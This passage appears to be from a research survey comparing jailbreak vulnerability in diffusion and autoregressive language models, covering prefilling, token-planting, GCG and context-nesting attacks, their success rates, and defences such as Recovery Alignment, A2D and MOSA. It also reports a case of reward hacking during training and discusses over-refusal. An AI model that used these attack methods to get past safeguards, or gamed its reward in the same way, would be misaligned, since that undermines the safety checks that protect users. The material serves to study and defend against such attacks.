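Both versions should make the same number of passes through the network, because revision tends to work better with more steps. The experimenter would also have to decide whether the sampler may revise the planted tokens. If it can't, the test measures only whether the model can write around them.

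Planting complying words in answers to harmful requests tests whether a model removes them. Tests should also plant refusals, which a safe model should keep when the request is harmful and remove when it is harmless. The harmless requests are needed because a model that turned every answer into an apology would otherwise get a perfect score. Researchers should report the share of planted tokens that survive as well as the share of harmful answers, and count garbled answers separately, since a judge may rate those as safe.

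*The Answer Is Not the State* tests whether diffusion models correct their answers when they receive correct, corrupt or no evidence, and it resets either the answer alone or the path that led to it. A safety version could erase only the opening of a contaminated answer in one condition and everything written so far in another. If the model returned to refusing only after the full reset, the text left by the partial reset would be keeping it compliant, and correcting a few words at a time would not be enough.

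The test would also have to be larger than most so far. With 100 requests per condition and rates near 50%, a difference of 10 percentage points is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Detecting such a difference four times out of five would take about 400 requests per condition, or fewer if both samplers answer the same requests and the analysis compares their results on each request.

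## Comparison with autoregressive models

Diffusion models differ from autoregressive models in their writing order and in which tokens can influence which others. Neither kind of model revises its tokens, so permanent commitment doesn't distinguish them. Yamabe and Sakuma compare the priming vulnerability to a weakness in left-to-right models that attackers had already exploited by writing the start of the answer for the model.

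### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the standard account of the older weakness, shallow alignment, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call alignment shallow if safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of the answer. They tested two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, on the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI collection, with GPT-4 as the judge. The wording of these models' refusals is about as fixed as that of LLaDA's. The chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the instruction-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

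Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening matters by making base models begin their answers with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model normally gave a harmful answer to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. With "I apologize" alone, the rate was about 14% for both models. The Llama 2 and Gemma base models, like those of LLaDA and Dream, thus continue a refusal that is supplied to them, so safety training can achieve most of the reduction in harmful answers by making a few opening words more likely.

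Qi and colleagues found signs that training takes this shortcut. They compared the predictions of the safety-trained model with those of its base model at each token of harmful answers. The two differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less after that. Jeung and colleagues' comparison for LLaDA, described earlier, is the diffusion counterpart.

This leaves the same kind of gap as training a diffusion model only from blanks. For a harmful answer $h$ with first token $h_1$,

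$$P_\theta(h \mid q) = P_\theta(h_1 \mid q)\; P_\theta(h_{>1} \mid q, h_1).$$

Training can push the left side to zero through the first factor alone and leave the second at 1.

Fine-tuning provides a more direct test. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original and barely restrained the rest. The final rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Constraining the first five tokens therefore preserved most of the model's safety, at least against this kind of training.

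### Prefilling and recovery examples

Prefilling means supplying the first tokens of an answer and letting the model continue. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can do it, and in 2024 Anthropic offered it to customers of its Claude models as a way to steer answers. Qi and colleagues prefilled the Llama 2 chat model with the first tokens of prepared harmful answers. They then trained the model to recover and repeated the attack. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

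| | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After recovery training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Each training example for recovery consists of a harmful request $q$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that follows directly, often in the middle of a sentence. The objective to be minimised is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(r \mid q, h_{\le k})\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid q')\bigr].$$

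In half the examples $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the others it is a random number from 1 to 100. The texts with nonzero $k$ are so unnatural that no human would write them and no safety-trained model would generate them on its own, which is presumably why ordinary training data lacks them. The second term preserves the model's original answers $y'$ to harmless requests $q'$, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 harmful requests for the training, and the model's win rate in AlpacaEval, a comparison of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

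Recovery training also helped against attacks that don't alter the answer directly. GCG uses the model's weights to find a string to add to the request, and optimizes that string only to make an agreeing opening likely. Recovery training reduced GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI from 36.5% to 18.4%, a much smaller improvement than the one against prefilling, which the training closely imitates.

Shallow alignment has persisted. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. A staged version of DPO raised the average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens to 9.0, from 3.3 with standard DPO, and resisted prefilling better. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, tested how well attacks written against one autoregressive model transfer to others. The most transferable attack had a success rate of about 43%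 and relies on the tendency to continue from an agreeing first word.

An autoregressive model that has begun a harmful answer may still encode the fact that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the network's activations there. The further a harmful answer had progressed, the more easily a simple classifier could use these activations to tell it from a harmless one. The activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Shallow alignment therefore seems to be partly a failure to use information present in the network's activations.

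### When time and position come apart

A left-to-right model generates tokens in order of position, whereas a diffusion sampler can commit the 60th token first and leave the opening masked until the end. Wang and colleagues therefore use the term "shallow-step alignment" to mean that a diffusion model's safety depends heavily on the tokens committed in the first few denoising steps, wherever they appear in the text. Their position experiments show that the opening tokens still matter most, so shallow alignment in diffusion models involves both a token's position and the step at which it is committed.

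Someone who controls the program that runs an autoregressive model can also force a word into the 50th position. But by then the model has generated the first 49 words without that word as input, and any refusal in them remains. In LLaDA, the same word can be in place before the first generation step, so it can keep the model from generating a refusal.

This makes the remedy of Qi and colleagues harder to apply to diffusion models. An attacker can give an autoregressive model 128 unfinished prefixes of a given 128-token answer, from 0 to 127 tokens long, and a modest training set can cover them all. A diffusion model can receive any subset of those tokens, and there are $2^{128}$ subsets, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. No training set will contain more than a tiny share of them, so the remedy depends on how well the training generalizes to other subsets.

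Diffusion models can also have less room to switch to a refusal. An autoregressive model can always break off after a planted opening and refuse, because nothing else in the answer is fixed. When planted tokens are scattered through the answer, a diffusion model has to fit its refusal between them. This might explain why prefilling levels off at 57% for Llama 2, whereas the rate for LLaDA reached 97% when Yamabe and Sakuma scattered 32 tokens over the answer. But the gap could also come from the models' very different safety training, or from the different requests and judges used in the tests.

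Diffusion and autoregressive models look most alike when the planted text is at the start. The table shows how the percentage of harmful answers changes.

| Text fixed at the start | Autoregressive models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, in a base model | Llama 2: 68.6 to 2.1; Gemma: 85.4 to 1.0 | LLaDA: 86.3 to 7.7; Dream: 66.5 to 10.9 |
| Complying text, in a safety-trained model | Llama 2 chat: 0 to 42.1 | LLaDA: 1.3 to 93.9; Dream: 1.9 to 74.1 |

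The first row is more trustworthy because no safety training interferes and all four models do roughly the same thing. The second row compares different kinds of planted text. Llama 2 received the first five tokens of a particular harmful answer, while LLaDA and Dream received a stock phrase that agrees to the request and promises instructions.

### Does the sampling method matter in itself?

The way a model chooses tokens might also affect its refusals even when no outsider interferes with the answer. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal throughout generation in both kinds of model. They concluded that the choice between autoregressive and diffusion sampling plays a central role in safety, and that its effect is distinct from that of the model's learned representations.

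Rahimi and colleagues compute a signal from the network's activations at each generation step to track how close the model is to refusing. In runs that end in harm, they found what they call incomplete internal recovery. The name suggests that the activations move back towards refusal but not far enough, which would not be visible in the text. They also built a jailbreak detector on this signal. The recovery finding resembles the one in *Any-Depth Alignment*, since in both cases the network's internal state contains more information about harm than its output does.

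Other work makes it plausible that sampling affects refusal. Qi and colleagues tested an older attack on the Llama 2 chat model that draws many answers under different sampling settings, without changing the weights or the request. It obtained harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) addresses the same problem in ordinary use, where developers increase randomness to get more varied answers. The method first checks whether the model would refuse if it always chose the most probable word. If so, it returns that refusal. Otherwise, it starts again with random sampling.

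Randomness seems to affect safety in opposite ways in the two kinds of model, though it applies to different choices. In an autoregressive model, it affects which word comes next, so the model will sometimes not refuse even when a refusal is the most likely opening. When Li and colleagues randomised LLaDA's sampler, they varied only the order in which it filled positions, and harmful answers became slightly rarer.

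Sampling and learned representations are distinct but not independent, because the damage a sampling method can do depends on what the weights predict once the usual opening is gone. After recovery training, the attack that redraws answers under different settings succeeded on 11.3% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 54.9% without the training.

### The argument that denoising suppresses harm

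*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, by Zeyuan He and colleagues, argues, by contrast, that diffusion models are harder to jailbreak because of the denoising process. The team ran the GCG attack against LLaDA 1.5 on JailbreakBench and had the model write strictly from left to right for a fairer comparison with autoregressive models. The attack succeeded in 16% of cases, while an earlier paper had reported about 50% for Llama 3. In the diffusion runs, agreeing words such as "Sure" often appeared in early steps and gave way to a refusal later.

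To describe this, the team defines a safety distance. Let $S$ be the set of all safe texts. With steps counted upwards, as in the earlier sections, the distance after $n$ steps is

$$D_n = 1 - P\bigl(x^{(n)} \in S\bigr),$$

the probability that the text at that step is not safe. The central assumption is that every denoising step shrinks it by some factor $\alpha_n$ below 1:

$$D_{n+1} \le \alpha_n D_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_n < 1.$$

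If an attack disturbs the state at step $m$ and generation ends at step $T$, then repeated use of the assumption gives

$$D_T \le D_m \prod_{n=m}^{T-1} \alpha_n.$$

With a constant factor of 0.95 and 64 remaining steps, the product is $0.95^{64}$, so the distance falls to about 4% of its value. With 32 steps, the number the team used in most experiments, about 19% is left. A factor of 0.99 leaves 53% after 64 steps, and a factor of 1 leaves the distance unchanged. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the size of the factors. The team calls the assumption a hypothesis and motivates it by analogy with the physics behind diffusion models, in which denoising moves a sample towards data to which the model assigns high probability.

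The team then estimates the distance by drawing several samples from the model at each step of a run and counting those that contain none of 28 phrases, most of them typical of refusals. Under GCG attacks on LLaDA 1.5, this estimate, averaged over 100 JailbreakBench prompts, fell during denoising.

### What the safety distance measures

Whether the distance can fall depends on which partly masked texts count as safe. If $S$ contains only finished texts, every unfinished answer lies outside it, and the distance stays at 1 until the sampler fills the last mask. If masks count as harmless, the distance starts at 0 and can only rise, because the sampler never removes an unsafe word once it has committed it.

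A more natural reading would be the probability that the run will end badly. But on average, that probability can't fall either. Writing $H$ for a harmful final answer,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(H \mid x^{(n+1)})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(H \mid x^{(n)})\bigr] = P(H).$$

Each run may become safer or more dangerous as it goes on. But if the forecasts are accurate, their average across all runs must, at every step, equal the share of runs that end in harm.

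The remaining possibility is the network's current guess at the whole text, including masked positions. This guess can become safer from step to step, and it fits the team's description of words that appear and vanish. But it can also seem to become safer when the model's tendency to refuse hasn't changed. Suppose the network predicts a four-token refusal phrase and gives each token a probability of 0.7. If the program draws the four tokens independently, only 24% of samples contain the full phrase. Once the sampler has committed all four tokens, every sample contains it. The measured distance would drop from 76% to zero, even though the refusal tokens were the most likely ones from the start.

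The phrase list also has the usual weaknesses of keyword matching, made worse by entries such as "Hello!", "As an" and "illegal". The team reports attack success both by keywords and by an evaluator that reads the answer, and the two are far apart. These are the percentages for JailbreakBench:

| Attack | LLaDA 1.5, keywords | LLaDA 1.5, evaluator | Dream, keywords | Dream, evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
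| None | 19 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| PAIR | 63 | 16 | 54 | 8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 63 | 16 | 24 | 5 |
| ReNeLLM | 97 | 64 | 82 | 11 |
| Context nesting | 93 | 87 | 78 | 33 |

All the attacks in the table work through the prompt alone. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo use other language models to write and improve jailbreak prompts.

For finished answers, the keyword rate and the estimated distance both equal the share of answers without a listed phrase. Under PAIR, the distance on LLaDA 1.5 should therefore end at roughly 63%. If it started near 100%, it was multiplied by an average factor of about 0.986 per step over 32 steps, a much slower decrease than a factor of 0.95 would produce. The evaluator must have judged most of the answers it passed as harmless on some basis other than a refusal phrase.

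The team also multiplies the estimated factors for each attack and finds products well below 1 for attacks that mostly fail and close to 1 for those that succeed. This looks like support for the theory, but each factor is the ratio of two consecutive distances, so the intermediate values cancel:

$$\prod_{n=0}^{T-1} \frac{D_{n+1}}{D_n} = \frac{D_T}{D_0}.$$

If the starting distance is close to 1, the product is almost equal to the final keyword rate. Its correlation with the harmfulness of the answers is then unsurprising, and is not evidence of anything that happened during generation.

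### The attacks for which the distance stays high

The team's results include an exception on LLaDA 1.5, where the distance remained high throughout denoising under ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a request and places it inside a larger, harmless-looking task. Rewording alone succeeded only about 10% of the time, so the placement must account for most of the attack's success. The team then tested the placement alone, which it calls context nesting, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time on LLaDA and 87% on LLaDA 1.5. On Google's Gemini Diffusion, it produced unsafe answers for five of ten requests, a result the team treats as preliminary. The attacker only needs to be able to send a prompt.

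This failure makes sense if denoising only reinforces the network's existing tendency. When a request looks like a form to complete, the first confident predictions fill in the form, which may leave little refusal for later steps to reinforce.

However, this exception does not hold on every model. In the paper's appendix, the distance under ReNeLLM falls on LLaDA Instruct and Dream. It does not fall on LLaDA 1.5, yet the evaluator's success rate for ReNeLLM was nearly the same there (64%) as on LLaDA Instruct (63%). A falling distance is evidently not a reliable sign that denoising has protected against an attack.

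### How both accounts can be right

At a masked position, the network can predict "Sure" at one step and "I" at the next, but it can't change a token once the sampler has committed it. This distinction resolves most of the apparent contradiction between the stepwise argument, in which later steps correct early harm, and path dependence, in which early tokens decide the outcome. The paper describes a decoding process that updates only masked positions, so the "Sure" that gives way to a refusal in the GCG runs must have been a prediction that the sampler had not yet committed.

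Suppose that a run leans towards compliance, and that at each step there is a 20% chance that the predictions swing back to refusal and a 5% chance that the sampler commits enough complying words to settle the outcome. If whichever happens first decides the run, 80% of runs end in refusal (0.20/0.25). If an attacker plants the complying words before the first step, the outcome is settled before the predictions can swing back. Committing more tokens per step should also make refusal less likely, because it gives the predictions less time to swing back.

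An answer can turn out safe even if its committed words remain in place. *GPO-V* describes "progressive" refusals, in which an answer opens with agreement and then turns into a refusal. The agreeing words stay, but later positions contradict them, much as in the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. *GPO-V* reports that this happens especially when an attack concentrates on a fixed opening, and attributes diffusion models' resistance to GCG to this behaviour. That explanation doesn't require a shrinking distance, only enough masked positions after the opening and a network that still favours refusal there.

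The two accounts disagree about timing. In the formula above, a disturbance of a given size does less harm the earlier it comes, because more steps remain to shrink it. The planting experiments suggest the opposite, since 94% of LLaDA's answers were unsafe when Wang and colleagues placed a complying phrase at the start of the answer before the first step. If the formula applied to that rate, the shrinking factors would have to multiply to at least 0.94, even if planting raised the distance to its maximum of 1, so there is almost no suppression for committed text.

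### Which comparisons are like for like

The gap between 16% and about 50% is weak evidence for a difference between the two kinds of model. The higher figure comes from another paper, and GCG success rates vary a good deal even for one autoregressive model. Qi and colleagues measured 36.5% and 65.6% on Llama 2 with two sets of requests. Attacks on diffusion models have also achieved rates above 16%. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 21% and 28% for GCG on LLaDA 1.5, depending on the benchmark, and Yamabe and Sakuma's prompt-only attack reached 58% on LLaDA.

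Attacks may also fail on diffusion models because they were designed for autoregressive ones. Gan and colleagues applied AutoDAN's prompts directly to LLaDA on HarmBench and got harmful answers in 11.5% of cases, compared with 17.7% for plain requests, probably because the prompts confused the model. When they instead took the harmful answers that AutoDAN had drawn from an autoregressive model and placed fragments of them among LLaDA's masks, the rate was 76.0%. For Dream, it rose from 6.5% to 76.5%. Placing fragments requires access to the masks, so comparing this method with typed prompts isn't fair. Still, the results show that a low success rate for borrowed prompts is little evidence of how firmly a model refuses.

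Diffusion models also vary too much for any one of them to represent the type. Context nesting succeeded in 87% of cases on LLaDA 1.5 and 33% on Dream, a wider gap than that between LLaDA 1.5 and Llama 3 under GCG. LLaDA 1.5 and Dream both generate text by denoising, so denoising can't explain the gap between them. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* also finds that prompt-based attacks are less effective on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream than on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o differs from these models in size, training and purpose, and a less capable model may be worse at following an elaborate prompt.

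Comparing a diffusion model with the autoregressive model it was built from would remove some of these differences. Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* that diffusion models built from autoregressive ones inherit those models' safety-related neurons. That would make Dream and Qwen2.5, which Dream was built from, a much better pair than LLaDA and Llama 3. Dream's later training still changed the weights, so a difference between Dream and Qwen2.5 could come from that training or from how Dream generates text.

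Only a comparison within one set of weights can isolate the effect of the sampling method. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion models and LLaDA with one-token blocks would both allow this, although LLaDA's network still attends to the masks that follow. The GCG experiment on LLaDA 1.5 provides half of such a comparison. It generated tokens left to right, and the attack's low success rate suggests that generating in a free order is not what stops it. The comparison still lacks a run with the same prompts and the usual confidence-based order.

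## Training models to recover from unsafe intermediate states

The obvious remedy is to train on the states that ordinary safety training misses. Qi and colleagues did this for left-to-right models by training on harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through. Writing such texts by hand for diffusion models would be laborious. Recovery Alignment avoids this by having the model generate its own answers and rewarding the safe ones. A2D trains the model to end the answer, so no one has to write refusals for these states. MOSA trains the model to refuse in the middle of its answer, but only when generation starts from a blank answer.

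### Recovery Alignment

Yamabe and Sakuma start with a request $q$ and a prepared harmful answer $h$. They keep about $n$ tokens of $h$ at random positions, mask the others, and let the model complete the text. A reward model then scores the finished answer $y$. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,h)}\bigl[R(q,y)\bigr], \qquad x^{(n)} \sim \text{mask}_n(h), \quad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, x^{(n)}).$$

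With $n=0$, this is the reward training from blanks that served as the control. The reward model is an existing network that scores answers for safety and usefulness, and the requests and answers come from BeaverTails, a public collection of about 30,000 pairs. Yamabe and Sakuma kept the harmless pairs in this collection because the model refused too much when they trained it on harmful pairs alone. The model therefore also practises finishing harmless answers from fragments, which should teach it to respond to the fragments' content and not merely their presence.

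The updates use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same request. The model writes six, and each reward $R_j$ becomes an advantage,

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one of the six answers refuses and receives a reward of 2, while the other five comply and receive −1. The refusal's advantage is then about 2.2, and each complying answer's is about −0.4. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep training stable.

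As in the control, the update uses the probability of a single pass from the starting state instead of the probability of the whole denoising process. In Recovery Alignment, the starting state contains planted tokens, so the update directly changes the predictions those tokens distort.

### Why the contamination grows

More planted tokens make for harder practice, but a model that cannot yet recover learns little from it. If all six answers comply, their rewards are nearly equal, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. Yamabe and Sakuma therefore increase the contamination steadily. At update $s$ out of $S = 2{,}500$, the number of planted tokens is

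$$n(s) = \Bigl\lfloor n_{\min} + \frac{s}{S}\,(n_{\max}-n_{\min}) \Bigr\rfloor.$$

They compared this schedule with two others, testing each with 16 planted tokens. Drawing the number of planted tokens at random for each update worked, but consistently less well. Keeping the number at its maximum throughout training did not work adequately for any maximum tried, because low ones never exposed the model to the harder states and high ones made learning too difficult.

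Contamination still has an upper limit under the schedule. Raising $n_{\max}$ made the model more robust up to a point, after which it learned to write meaningless text. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. It probably happens because the reward model scores nonsense higher than a harmful answer, and nonsense is easier to fit around many planted tokens than a sensible refusal.

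### How well the model recovers

The table shows attack success rates in per cent after Recovery Alignment, for the JailbreakBench requests and with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | No attack | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 50.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 43.0 |
| MMaDA MixCoT | 3.3 | 6.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 34.3 | 79.3 |

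For LLaDA at step 16, 8.3% is much better than the 76.7% that remained after reward training from blanks. MMaDA recovers less reliably. It refused far fewer requests than LLaDA to begin with, and extending an existing refusal to new states may be easier than teaching refusal and recovery together.

This test is unusually favourable to the method because training and testing create contaminated states in the same way, by randomly masking a prepared harmful answer. Only the requests and answers differ. Attacks that work differently are a better test of how far the training generalises. The next table gives their success rates against LLaDA, again in per cent and judged by GPT-4o.

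| Attack | Access | Original | Trained from blanks | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | writes into the answer | 67.3 | 40.7 | 1.0 |
| DIJA | writes into the answer | 92.0 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| First-Step GCG | prompt and model weights | 58.0 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | prompt | 44.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| Crescendo | prompts over several turns | 81.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| ReNeLLM | prompt | 92.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

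DIJA still succeeds about a third of the time. It plants whole phrases in a planned layout, which scattered tokens resemble only loosely.

The improvement against PAIR and Crescendo is more surprising, because neither attack modifies the answer directly. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any harmful answer has to pass through harmful intermediate states, whatever the attack. A model that fails to detect harm in the prompt can then still detect it in the partly generated answer. The control supports this explanation, since training from blanks helped much less.

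ReNeLLM is the exception in this table. The rate after Recovery Alignment varied by 8 points between runs, so 72.3% is not clearly lower than the control's 75.7%. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the rate was 45.0% after Recovery Alignment and 68.3% for the control. On 50 AdvBench requests judged by GPT-4o, the rates were 56% and 96%. Recovery training therefore probably helps against disguised requests, but how much depends heavily on the judge and the test set. With GPT-4o as the judge, MMaDA showed no improvement on JailbreakBench.

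### What Recovery Alignment costs

Training took about 16 hours on four H100 processors, mostly because the model has to write several answers for every update. Yamabe and Sakuma then tested the trained model on eleven benchmarks of general ability. LLaDA's average rose from 52.2% to 52.6%, though its scores fell on some benchmarks and rose on others.

| Benchmark | Original | Trained from blanks | Recovery Alignment |
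|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 74.4 | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.9 | 28.9 | 30.4 |

The HumanEval drop amounts to only eight of 164 problems, so it could be partly chance. LLaDA 1.5's score also fell, from 21.3% to 18.9%. The PIQA loss is more convincing because the test is much larger and LLaDA 1.5 lost even more, falling from 74.9% to 70.6%. Training from blanks lowered each model's PIQA score by less than a point, so most of the loss comes from the contaminated starts. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the cause is forgetting or a change in answer style.

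None of the eleven benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, which matters because the developers had seen too many refusals in an earlier version.

### A2D: ending a harmful answer

Jeung and colleagues train the model to fill the gaps in a harmful answer with end tokens. Their training data consists of a harmful set of 1,733 harmful requests with unsafe answers, and a retain set of 1,288 safe answers, some to ordinary requests and some to requests that are or look harmful. These counts come from the paper's appendix and add up to 3,021, but the main text gives the total as 30,000.

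The procedure masks each answer at a random level between almost nothing and everything, as in LLaDA's original training. Only the target changes. For a masked position $i$ in answer $y$ it is

$$y_*^i = \begin{cases}\text{end token} & \text{if } y \text{ is in the harmful set},\\ y^i & \text{if } y \text{ is in the retain set.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm labels every masked position in a harmful answer, including those that held words such as "the", although Jeung and colleagues describe this as labelling harmful spans. The network therefore learns to classify the answer as a whole. Because the masking level varies, training covers answers ranging from nearly blank to nearly finished.

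The end token was a sensible choice because the network already produces it often, and in long runs. When Jeung and colleagues used a symbol the network had never seen, the protection was similar, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 60.5%, compared with 63.2% for the end token. With the common word "the", the score was 55.7%, presumably because the network also uses that word for other purposes.

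The next table shows attack success rates on 160 HarmBench requests before and after training. For the "Complying start" column, the researchers fixed words of agreement at the beginning of the answer.

| Model | Direct request | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Complying start | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6 → 2.1 | 77.5 → 12.3 | 56.5 → 16.7 | 69.6 → 1.9 | 82.9 → 1.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 12.7 → 5.0 | 70.6 → 11.3 | 58.3 → 22.1 | 67.7 → 3.8 | 82.7 → 3.5 |
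| Dream | 0.2 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 3.8 | 41.5 → 9.4 | 64.0 → 0.0 | 84.4 → 0.0 |

The attacks that write into the answer, previously the most successful or close to it, now almost never work. Disguised prompts remain the larger problem. The order in which the sampler fills positions makes little difference to DIJA, whose success rate stayed below 4% in all five orders tested. PAIR was more sensitive to the order. It succeeded against the trained LLaDA in 8.8% of cases when the sampler wrote right to left and 22.5% when it wrote left to right.

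Jeung and colleagues also built a harder test, in which a harmful answer is missing only one sentence. Models trained with A2D almost never supplied that sentence. For Dream, the attack never succeeded after A2D training, but it succeeded more than 60% of the time after every other training method they tried.

The training uses no more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, and about a third as much as preference optimisation. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6% to 66.2% on general tests and from 41.4% to 40.6% on mathematics and science, but rose from 32.6% to 35.0% on programming. The idea also works for left-to-right models, at least against attacks that plant a complying opening. A simplified version lowered the success rate of these attacks from 47.5% to zero for Qwen2.5 and from 46.3% to zero for Llama 3.1, but PAIR still succeeded against Llama 3.1 in 29.4% of cases.

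### The end token as an alarm

Jeung and colleagues interpret the trained network as a text generator with a built-in harm classifier. Let $c$ be the visible context, $\eta(c)$ the estimated probability that it belongs to a harmful answer, and $g(v \mid c)$ the probability that the generator alone would give to token $v$. Then, approximately,

$$p_\theta(\text{end} \mid c) \approx \eta(c), \qquad p_\theta(v \mid c) \approx \bigl(1-\eta(c)\bigr)\,g(v \mid c).$$

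A program can therefore detect harmful output by monitoring the probability of the end token at every step, without running a second model. This probability is high from the start for openly harmful requests, but for disguised ones it can begin low and rise sharply once the answer turns harmful. In one published example, the output begins with a sentence agreeing to the request, followed only by end tokens.

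The formula also suggests where false alarms are likely. The end token becomes the top prediction when $\eta$ exceeds $(1-\eta)\,g_{\max}$, where $g_{\max}$ is the probability of the best ordinary word. This means

$$\eta > \frac{g_{\max}}{1+g_{\max}}.$$

To cut off a passage, the estimated probability of harm has to exceed one half when the generator is sure of the next word, but only 0.2 when the most likely word has a probability of 0.25. A harmless passage that could continue in many ways is therefore easier to cut off than a predictable one.

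An alarm based on the end token can also be wrong because a high probability may only mean that the answer is short. Jeung and colleagues therefore check the first masked position at the first step, where even a one-word answer needs a word. If the end token's probability there exceeds a threshold, the program stops and returns nothing. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 rejected AdvBench requests about six times as fast as without the check. A threshold of 0.8 made it 19.3 times as fast but caused more false alarms.

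XSTest measures false refusals using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The A2D models refused none of these prompts without the early check. With the check at 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 refused 1.6%.

The results were less favorable on longer prompts. Jeung and colleagues tested the 70 longest prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The original LLaDA answered 55.7% of them and the A2D version 47.1%, a difference of six prompts. LLaDA 1.5 improved from 45.7% to 54.3%, also a difference of six, and Dream fell from 14.3% to 12.9%, a difference of one. These changes are too small and too mixed to show that A2D makes models refuse more. The results also don't support the paper's conclusion that A2D works on long prompts "without false rejections", since the A2D-trained LLaDA failed to comply with more than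 half of them. Plain refusal training did clearly worse, reducing LLaDA's compliance to 25.7%.

### MOSA and the middle of the answer

*Where to Start Alignment?* proposes Middle-tOken Safety Alignment (MOSA), which relies on a claimed asymmetry between attacker and defender in diffusion models. In a left-to-right model, both compete to control the opening words. The paper argues that in a diffusion model the middle tokens matter more for safety, and that the defender can train them directly while the attacker can hardly influence them.

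The evidence for the last point comes from GCG, an attack that uses a model's weights to optimise a prompt. Xie and colleagues tested it against LLaDA on 100 AdvBench requests. It succeeded for 33% of them when aimed at the first token of the answer, but only 2% when aimed at the thirtieth. Asking the model to place a given phrase in the middle of its answer also failed. They attribute both results to LLaDA's tendency to write roughly from start to finish. In 128-token answers produced in 32 steps, the average position of newly committed tokens rose almost linearly with each step, for both harmless and harmful requests. Dream and MMaDA showed the same tendency.

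The asymmetry holds only for attackers who are limited to prompts, which is the paper's threat model. An attacker who can write into the answer can insert text at the thirtieth position as easily as at the first. Even for prompts, the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker doesn't need to force a particular phrase into a particular position. First-Step GCG, the prompt-only attack by Yamabe and Sakuma, targets the whole answer at once and succeeded far more often, so 2% is not an upper limit on how often prompts can manipulate the middle of an answer. If the model writes in blocks, that alone would also produce much of the left-to-right order, and a different setting might weaken the protection.

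For training, MOSA uses a list of safe sentences and a list of harmful ones. Each safe sentence declines the request and ends with an end token, which limits how much harm can follow a compromised opening. At each update, the procedure draws one sentence from each list, $s^+$ and $s^-$, and slides it along a window from the 20th to the 60th token. The reward compares the best fit of each sentence:

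$$R = \max_k \sum_j \log p_\theta\bigl(s^+_j \text{ at } k+j-1\bigr) - \max_k \sum_j \log p_\theta\bigl(s^-_j \text{ at } k+j-1\bigr).$$

A penalty keeps the model close to the original. The paper calls the method reinforcement learning, but it has more in common with preference training because the reward comes from the network's predictions, not from finished answers. Training therefore also takes very little compute, about 12 minutes on two A100 processors for 3,000 harmful questions.

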